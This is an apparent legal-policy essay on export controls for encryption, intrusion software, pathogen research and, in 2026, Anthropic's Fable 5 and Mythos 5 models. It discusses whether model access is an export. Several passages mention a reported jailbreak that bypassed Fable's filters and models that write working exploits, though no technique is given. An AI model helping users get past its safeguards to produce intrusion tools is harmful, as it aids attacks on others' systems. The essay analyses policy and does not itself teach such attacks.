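### Encryption and the length of a key

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market encryption software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles their number.

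| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Key length was an excellent legal line because anybody could check it and it measured fairly directly whether intelligence agencies could still read a message, which was the government's worry. But computers soon became fast enough to find short keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then, ordinary shops and banks needed keys well above the export limit to protect their customers' card numbers.

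President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that American police could open, and the government dropped the condition in 1998.

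Individuals had already found ways around the controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators looked into Zimmermann for about three years, but he was never charged. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published its source code in book form, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

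Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. Bernstein argued that this was censorship in advance. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California agreed by two votes to one, holding that the source code was speech and the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing.

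Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it electronically. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the controls, but sent the case back for a judge to consider the new regulations. It said the government may regulate what code does if it can show a real harm that the rule would reduce.

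These rulings would help a researcher who publishes training code more than a company that publishes model weights, because programmers read source code but people learn little from reading billions of weights. A lawyer could still argue that publishing weights communicates something to other researchers, who study and modify them. But the reasoning in Junger's case would still allow the government to restrict what the weights can do if it had good evidence of harm.

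In January 2000 the US government largely stopped restricting encryption exports by key length. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most private customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. But a company still needs a licence to sell certain penetration-testing software with encryption to defence or intelligence agencies in many countries, according to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

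The old limits on encryption exports did lasting damage to defenders. Foreign customers of American software companies had to accept keys that a student could break, and many developers kept weak export modes in their products for years after the limits ended. In 2015, two groups of researchers showed that attackers could force connections to many websites into these modes and then break the encryption.

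But the controls did have some effect. People who went looking for strong encryption could use PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software, and large companies obeyed the limits. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and recommended relaxing them gradually rather than abolishing them. The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with the harm. The delay in ordinary products was useful to intelligence agencies because their targets used those products too, but an AI law that limits ordinary assistants would do little to protect a water utility from attackers who are willing to look for something else.

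### Controlling the launcher but not the exploit

In the early 2010s, researchers found Western spyware on the devices of dissidents in the Middle East. Franceschi-Bicchierai recounts in *From PGP to Mythos* that several governments responded by extending the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement under which member states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Each member must then write the agreed list into its own law.

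The entries added in 2013 depended on a definition of "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract data, change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

The entries controlled systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sold police a console for infecting phones would need a licence, but a victim who sent the infected phone to a laboratory abroad would not. Just Security explains that the aim was to regulate commercial spyware such as FinFisher, but not vulnerability information or automatic updaters. It doubts that the text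 achieved this, because an intrusion tool is hard to separate from the software that runs it.

The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), critics objected that the entries covered more than their drafters intended, that companies would need licences for legitimate security work, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, thought the definition covered their own products, which also hook into a system and change its code. The control on technology would have covered proof-of-concept exploits, so a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to explain to that company how an attacker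 could use it.

Researchers had evidence that such fears were realistic. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the rule was difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members agreed to three changes, which Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part, described in The Hill as important clarifications. The phrase "command and control" replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. The members also exempted products limited to ordinary software updates and, most importantly for researchers, technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms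 require the exchange to involve people responsible for fixing the problem, so sending an exploit technique to the software's maker qualifies but selling it to a broker does not.

### The American rule of 2021

The United States added the revised entries to its own law in October 2021. Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified to produce, deliver or direct intrusion software. Another entry covers equipment for the same purposes, and a third covers technology for developing intrusion software.

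A new exception for authorised cybersecurity exports, known as ACE, removes the licence requirement for most destinations. It does not cover embargoed countries, and it generally excludes government customers in many countries, including China and Russia. In some of those countries, private customers can receive controlled items only in certain cases. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies qualify, as do people who need the items to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident.

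Under a condition that applies everywhere, an exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's authorisation. Export law thus recognises authorisation as the most important difference between attackers and defenders. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. An exporter of a few expensive tools can reasonably ask each buyer how the tools will be used. An AI company with millions of users would know that some of them will attack somebody, but not which ones.

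The rule leaves much uncontrolled, according to BIS's answers to exporters' questions. It does not control exploits, even secret ones, or any published software. It also does not control vulnerability scanners, which find weaknesses without exploiting them. Running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network is not an export. A testing product with encryption usually falls under the older encryption entries, which take precedence over 4D004.

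Each of these exclusions protects legitimate work but can also help attackers. A company may need a licence to sell a tool for delivering exploits, but a programmer can publish the same tool for free without one. Export law of this kind would not have applied to ARTEX, the attack tool described earlier, even if an American had published it for free download.

The government and outside lawyers disagreed about the burden on exporters. BIS estimated the yearly paperwork at $2,520, based on 170 extra applications at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour. It assumed that about 1,010 shipments under the new entries could use the exception and about 50 would need a licence. But it had no trade data for those entries, and its estimate covers only the time spent on forms. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the exception as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of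 exports. One of BIS's own examples supports this. An American specialist may train a partner company's security team in a restricted country without a licence, but needs one if a few of that country's officials attend. Someone therefore has to check who will attend each course, and BIS's estimate does not include that work.

### Europe's rules on surveillance

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, includes the Wassenaar entries in its list and adds a catch-all for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". These are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that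 the buyer intends such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

This catch-all is better suited to protecting dissidents than power grids. A tool made only to shut down pumps is not designed for surveillance, so the catch-all would not apply to it, although the listed entry for intrusion tools might. A general assistant can analyse intercepted messages, but its developer did not specially design it for covert surveillance.

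Some evidence suggests that licensing has restrained commercial spyware makers. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without the necessary licence. The business had already collapsed during the investigation. Italy revoked the general export licence of another spyware maker, Hacking Team, in 2016. The American rule on hacking tools had the same purpose. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) quotes the Commerce Department as wanting to ensure that US companies are not "fueling authoritarian practices".

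However, the effect of licensing depends on the officials who grant the licences. In 2022, Greece acknowledged that it had approved exports of the Intellexa group's Predator spyware to Madagascar. Spyware companies also have offices, brochures and government customers, which makes them easier to find and prosecute than a criminal with a downloaded tool. The success against FinFisher therefore suggests that such a law could restrain sellers of specialised attack systems, but it offers little evidence about whether the law could restrain anonymous intruders.

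### Is a general model already "specially designed"?

GPT-6 Astra can write complete exploits for a web browser. Such an exploit would normally meet the definition of intrusion software, because it gets past the browser's protections and makes the computer run an outsider's instructions. In everyday language, Astra is therefore software that generates intrusion software. Entry 4D004 would cover it if a model counts as software and the developer specially designed or modified Astra to generate intrusion software.

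The developer would argue that no property of a general assistant is "peculiarly responsible" for writing exploits, since the same training lets it debug a spreadsheet. The garage-door opener gives this argument little support, because that device falls outside the entry only by performing too poorly for the controlled function, and the best models perform very well. In its note on the definition, BIS also accepts that different products may share the relevant properties. The developer therefore cannot win just by showing that its model's skills have ordinary uses. The government would have to show that some property resulting from development has a "central or special" causal relationship to the function, which would be hard to show for broad training on text and code.

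Even if the catch covered the assistant, the release for general-purpose software would probably exempt it. The release applies when the developer did not have a particular product or type of product in mind, a test that suits aircraft parts better than AI. The developer of an assistant can usually use plans and marketing documents to prove that it had no such product in mind. Its safety reports might show that it expected the model to write exploits, but that is different from building software for use with a particular product.

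The better view is that a general assistant is not specially designed for generating intrusion software, however well it can do so. The answer probably changes if a developer trains a version further to write exploits, because the entry also covers software "modified" for that purpose. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are harder to classify, because a customer who received the weights of either would get the same model. A prosecutor could argue that the whole Mythos product, with its looser filters, is a version modified for security work, although Anthropic did not have to train new abilities into the model to make it.

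Classifying a model under 4D004 would affect only some ways of supplying it. If Anthropic ran the model in the United States and a foreign customer used it over the internet, BIS's answer about penetration testing suggests that access alone would not be an export. The exploits the model wrote would not be controlled, but its explanations might be, as technology for developing intrusion software, unless they went to someone responsible for fixing the flaw. A Just Security article on model outputs says that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information, although the rules were designed for discrete transfers. Published weights would normally be exempt as published software. The old entry would therefore restrict selling a copy to one foreign company more than giving the model to everyone, although a law meant to keep dangerous models from attackers should do the opposite.

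### Pathogens by name

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of dangerous agents, and in 2002 extended it to cover possession. Laboratories must now register with the Federal Select Agent Program before holding any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, and the government checks the people who handle them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and describes this programme as a partial exception. The programme is also the main federal control on privately funded research.

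A laboratory can easily tell whether its freezer contains a listed germ, and an order like Harris's would now be illegal. It is hard to say how many attacks the list has prevented, because few people have attempted one. The list offers less protection against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an army scientist who already worked with it.

A list of pathogens also does not show what a scientist plans to do with them. In 2011 research groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka changed bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The danger came from the experiment at least as much as from the starting virus. The US government responded in 2012 with a special review policy for research it funded, which applied only if the work involved one of 15 listed agents and one of seven types of experiment.

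Researchers could still produce dangerous results by working with agents outside the first list of 15. In 2018 a Canadian team described assembling horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox was not on the list and is not known to endanger people, but the same methods could help someone recreate smallpox, a related virus.

### Pathogens by expected result

The present US policy, dated 20 July 2026, gives up the list for most purposes. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers an experiment with any biological agent if it could do one of the following:

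- make the agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- make the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- make it more stable or easier to spread;
- change which species or tissues it infects;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent.

The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. If it is intended to produce one of the seven results, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research under the policy, and federal agencies may not fund it. If it could only potentially produce such a result, an independent review body must first recommend it. The "potential" category covers results that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes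 those that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy replaces earlier policies on dual-use research but leaves the select-agent rules in force. Like the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons, it can apply to an agent that nobody has made yet. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned for stricter rules, welcomes this. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no number of lists can cover everything biology might produce.

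This wider coverage leaves scientists with less certainty. To make vaccines, manufacturers adapt flu viruses to grow in hens' eggs, which changes how the viruses infect their hosts. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and reviewers must weigh a contribution to treatments against the risk. But a scientist has to predict both the biological result and its effect on society before applying for funding. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, not clarify them.

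A research team that fails to recognise and report unexpected gain-of-function work may lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said the policy did not cover. Cautious scientists might therefore avoid useful work that is close to what the policy covers. The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff argued in August that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that they confuse ordinary research on gene function with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example in which the dangerous kind helped produce a drug, vaccine or test. The policy is too new for either side to have evidence of its effects.

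The policy also leaves companies that take no federal money free to do the prohibited experiments, although it encourages them to adopt similar oversight. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy itself says Congress would have to act to stop all such research.

The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, even using software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. This line makes sense in biology, because turning a design into a living virus takes a laboratory, materials and skill. An AI law could not easily draw the same line for hacking, because an intruder can use an exploit on any vulnerable system within reach seconds after a model writes it.

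Companies that make DNA to order face a similar change. Until this autumn they mainly compared each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October the federal standard requires them to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it by 2 October. Comparing a sequence with a list takes a computer moments, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is still partly a research problem. A law that covered AI models based on what they can do would put developers in the same position if it took effect before anyone had agreed on the tests.

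## What happened when export law was applied to AI models?

The American export control list had no entry for AI models until January 2025. In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened controls on advanced chips and added entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws on frontier AI now use the same threshold.

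The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Exports to the first tier needed no licence. Licence applications would probably be approved for the second tier and refused for the third, which included China. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* adds that the rule presumed that renting out certain computing services would lead to an unauthorised export of a covered model. Open-weight models were exempt. The practical reason, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), is that nobody can contain weights after publication.

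Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced what BIS called a rescission, but the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* wrongly treats the rule as gone from the date of the announcement. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), compares two versions of the press release, one saying the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so ignoring the rule carried some risk.

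In June 2026, the government still had a published definition of the models whose weights needed an export licence. It did not rely on that definition when it acted against Anthropic. The definition would have been little use, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had sent these letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. Those earlier letters concerned particular customers, and public rules often followed.

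Lutnick's letter, which named no customers, required a licence to export the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions the letter covered: sending a model out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Foreign persons included some of Anthropic's own engineers, since the term broadly covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States.

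The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

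Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable. Mythos has far weaker safeguards, so the government let the more dangerous product return first. That makes sense if the government's concern was who the customers were, since it knew the organisations on the list and could not know the users of a public assistant.

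On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable was available again the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's own published list of commitments included earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

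### The government's reasons

In the letter, officials said they feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was the bypass of Fable's filters that Amazon's researchers had found. Rozenshtein writes that David Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort, after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

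Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who had made that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Little more has become public, and in August five senators still described the original concern as undisclosed.

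Some observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The company had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the blacklisting was right. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release. None of this proves a motive, and officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties.

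### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section lets the department put interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

A model that finds unknown flaws in software fits the everyday meaning of "emerging technology" well enough. It is harder to say whether the department followed the right procedure. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817, as they read it, requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, published by Representative Liccardo's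 office, 2026). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licence applications. This does not fully answer the members, because if the statute requires a process for identifying a technology, that requirement should apply whether the department then imposes the control by letter or by regulation. The department has a better argument in the word "interim", which suggests that Congress wanted it to be able to act before a full process was over.

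The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". The section covers the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter also applied to civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in Norway.

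Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis to the fear about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. The government could argue that access can be diverted through third countries. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Norwegian name, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not tell such a user from a real Norwegian. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence for almost any online service that a spy might find useful. It also does not explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could identify. Rozenshtein points out that such a control can bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worries the government.

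### Is an answer an export?

Both grounds concern exports, reexports and transfers, so both depend on whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user. Only the prompt and the answer travel, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Under export law's deemed-export rule, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague in Texas has legally exported them to Brazil. The meaning of "release" is therefore very important, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim Anthropic releases: the weights, access to the running model, or the answers.

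The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. An employee who works with them directly has probably received a release under export law, but hardly anyone else has.

The letter needed to cover access, but the department's own guidance weighs against treating access as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software on somebody else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users do not see the model's weights or source code.

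The department might answer that users can extract the model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why answering a prompt should be a release just because users might distill the model.

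The comparison is good but imperfect. Someone distilling a model does not need to reconstruct anything, since a student model that has learned the teacher's hacking skills is useful in itself. Distillation also takes many answers: the student in the earlier example learned from 5 trillion tokens, or 500 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. A distiller with a narrower aim would need far fewer, but still many more than a typical customer asks for. So the argument might support a control on bulk collection of answers, but it does not support treating each foreign customer as the recipient of an export.

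Anthropic does send the models' answers to users, and Rozenshtein suggests that some of these might themselves count as technology because they give a user information "necessary" to develop controlled tools for cyberattacks. This avoids the difficulty about release, but it covers only the answers that contain such information. A foreigner who asks for a cover letter receives nothing controlled. To ban all access because some answers might be controlled, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The government's letter did not include that argument. It named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

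The three theories give different results for different people:

| Person | Weights | Access | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works on the weights | Export | Export | Only if an answer contains controlled technology |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto who has Fable tidy up code for law firms | No export | Export | No export |
| Customer abroad who gets past the filters and learns how to develop intrusion software | No export | Export | Probably an export |

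Only the access theory covers all three, and it has the least support in existing law. Export law also does not control published technology and software. If giving someone access to Fable releases the model, Anthropic had been releasing it to anyone who opened an account, which looks rather like publication. The government could reply that letting people use a model does not make the model public, but that is close to conceding that use is not a release. Mythos is different, because only selected organisations could use it.

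Mayer Brown adds that the department had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to this kind of model.

Sanctions law may not have served the government any better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well count as such. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

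### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint argued the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. The complaint also argued that Fable's answers are informational materials.

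A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court has ruled on whether access to a model is an export. An eighteen-day order can do considerable damage to a small company and still end before a judge rules on the merits, so courts may not review the next one either.

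In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items that export law already covers. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, which is awkward for the department because in June it appeared to assume it already had this power. The government could say that the bill only confirms existing authority, but members of Congress described it as an expansion. The bill had not become law by November and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January.

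Even this bill would not have settled the whole dispute over Fable. It covers remote access to items "subject to" the export regulations, so the department would still have had to explain why a running model is such an item. But the bill would have made the old opinions on cloud software much less of an obstacle.

### The November rule on chips

The department took up remote access again in the autumn, this time for hardware. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that an interim rule restricting this access took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's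 text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that starts serving such a customer later needs permission at that point.

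WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to BIS's earlier guidance that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the regulations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), however, BIS maintains that the practice has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China.

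The rule covers chip rental in detail but does not settle whether prompting a hosted model is an export. It regulates people who supply or run chips, and asking an assistant a question is not renting a data centre in any ordinary sense. The rule also finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, apparently along with entry 4E091, so the United States ended November with no listed control on the weights of its most capable models.

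### Two names and no definition

The chip rule gives companies a number to calculate and a type of customer to look for, and it invites comments until 19 January. Lutnick's letter included none of these because it named two specific models. This approach has real advantages in an emergency. Nobody had to decide how many operations make a model dangerous or what counts as a cyber weapon, no other company's assistant was affected by mistake, and the order worked within hours.

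But other developers could not tell from the letter whether their own models might be restricted next. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. The four House members asked whether the capability that worried the department was unique to one model, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and what guidance other developers could rely on. Anthropic could not be sure of the standard either. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to justify restrictions, no company could release a new model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness of that kind. The letter also identified the models by name, so a successor with a new version number would apparently not have been covered until Lutnick sent another letter.

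Private letters also avoid some of the checks on ordinary rules. Federal agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can reject them by a special procedure. The GAO decision on the AI Diffusion Rule explains that this duty does not cover rules addressed to one identified entity and based on its particular circumstances. The June letter fits that description fairly well.

The letter may still influence companies that never received one. Under the June executive order, giving the government early access, up to 30 days before release, is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't participate. A developer can therefore guess that cooperation is wise without knowing which test results would lead to a restriction.

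In August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can fix, and an ability that creates unacceptable risk. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they warn that customers who cannot predict such orders will turn to Chinese models. They note that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June shutdown. This is weak evidence at most, since share prices move for many reasons, but a hospital that had built its security work on Fable would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

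Export law does offer a more public route. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish a control on models above stated technical parameters. Every developer could then tell whether the control covered its models, though BIS would first have to choose the parameters.

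## Who should decide which models are covered?

Someone has to set the parameters of a control on AI models, and someone has to decide whether a particular model meets them. Two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model, so a legislature has to decide whose result counts and what a developer can do about a mistake.

### A classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, leaves that determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the head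 of CISA and others. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so its staff know a good deal about what makes a tool dangerous.

Designation has no automatic consequences. A developer may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier version allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue under it to challenge a designation. Developers can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the designation, according to Christopher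 Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank.

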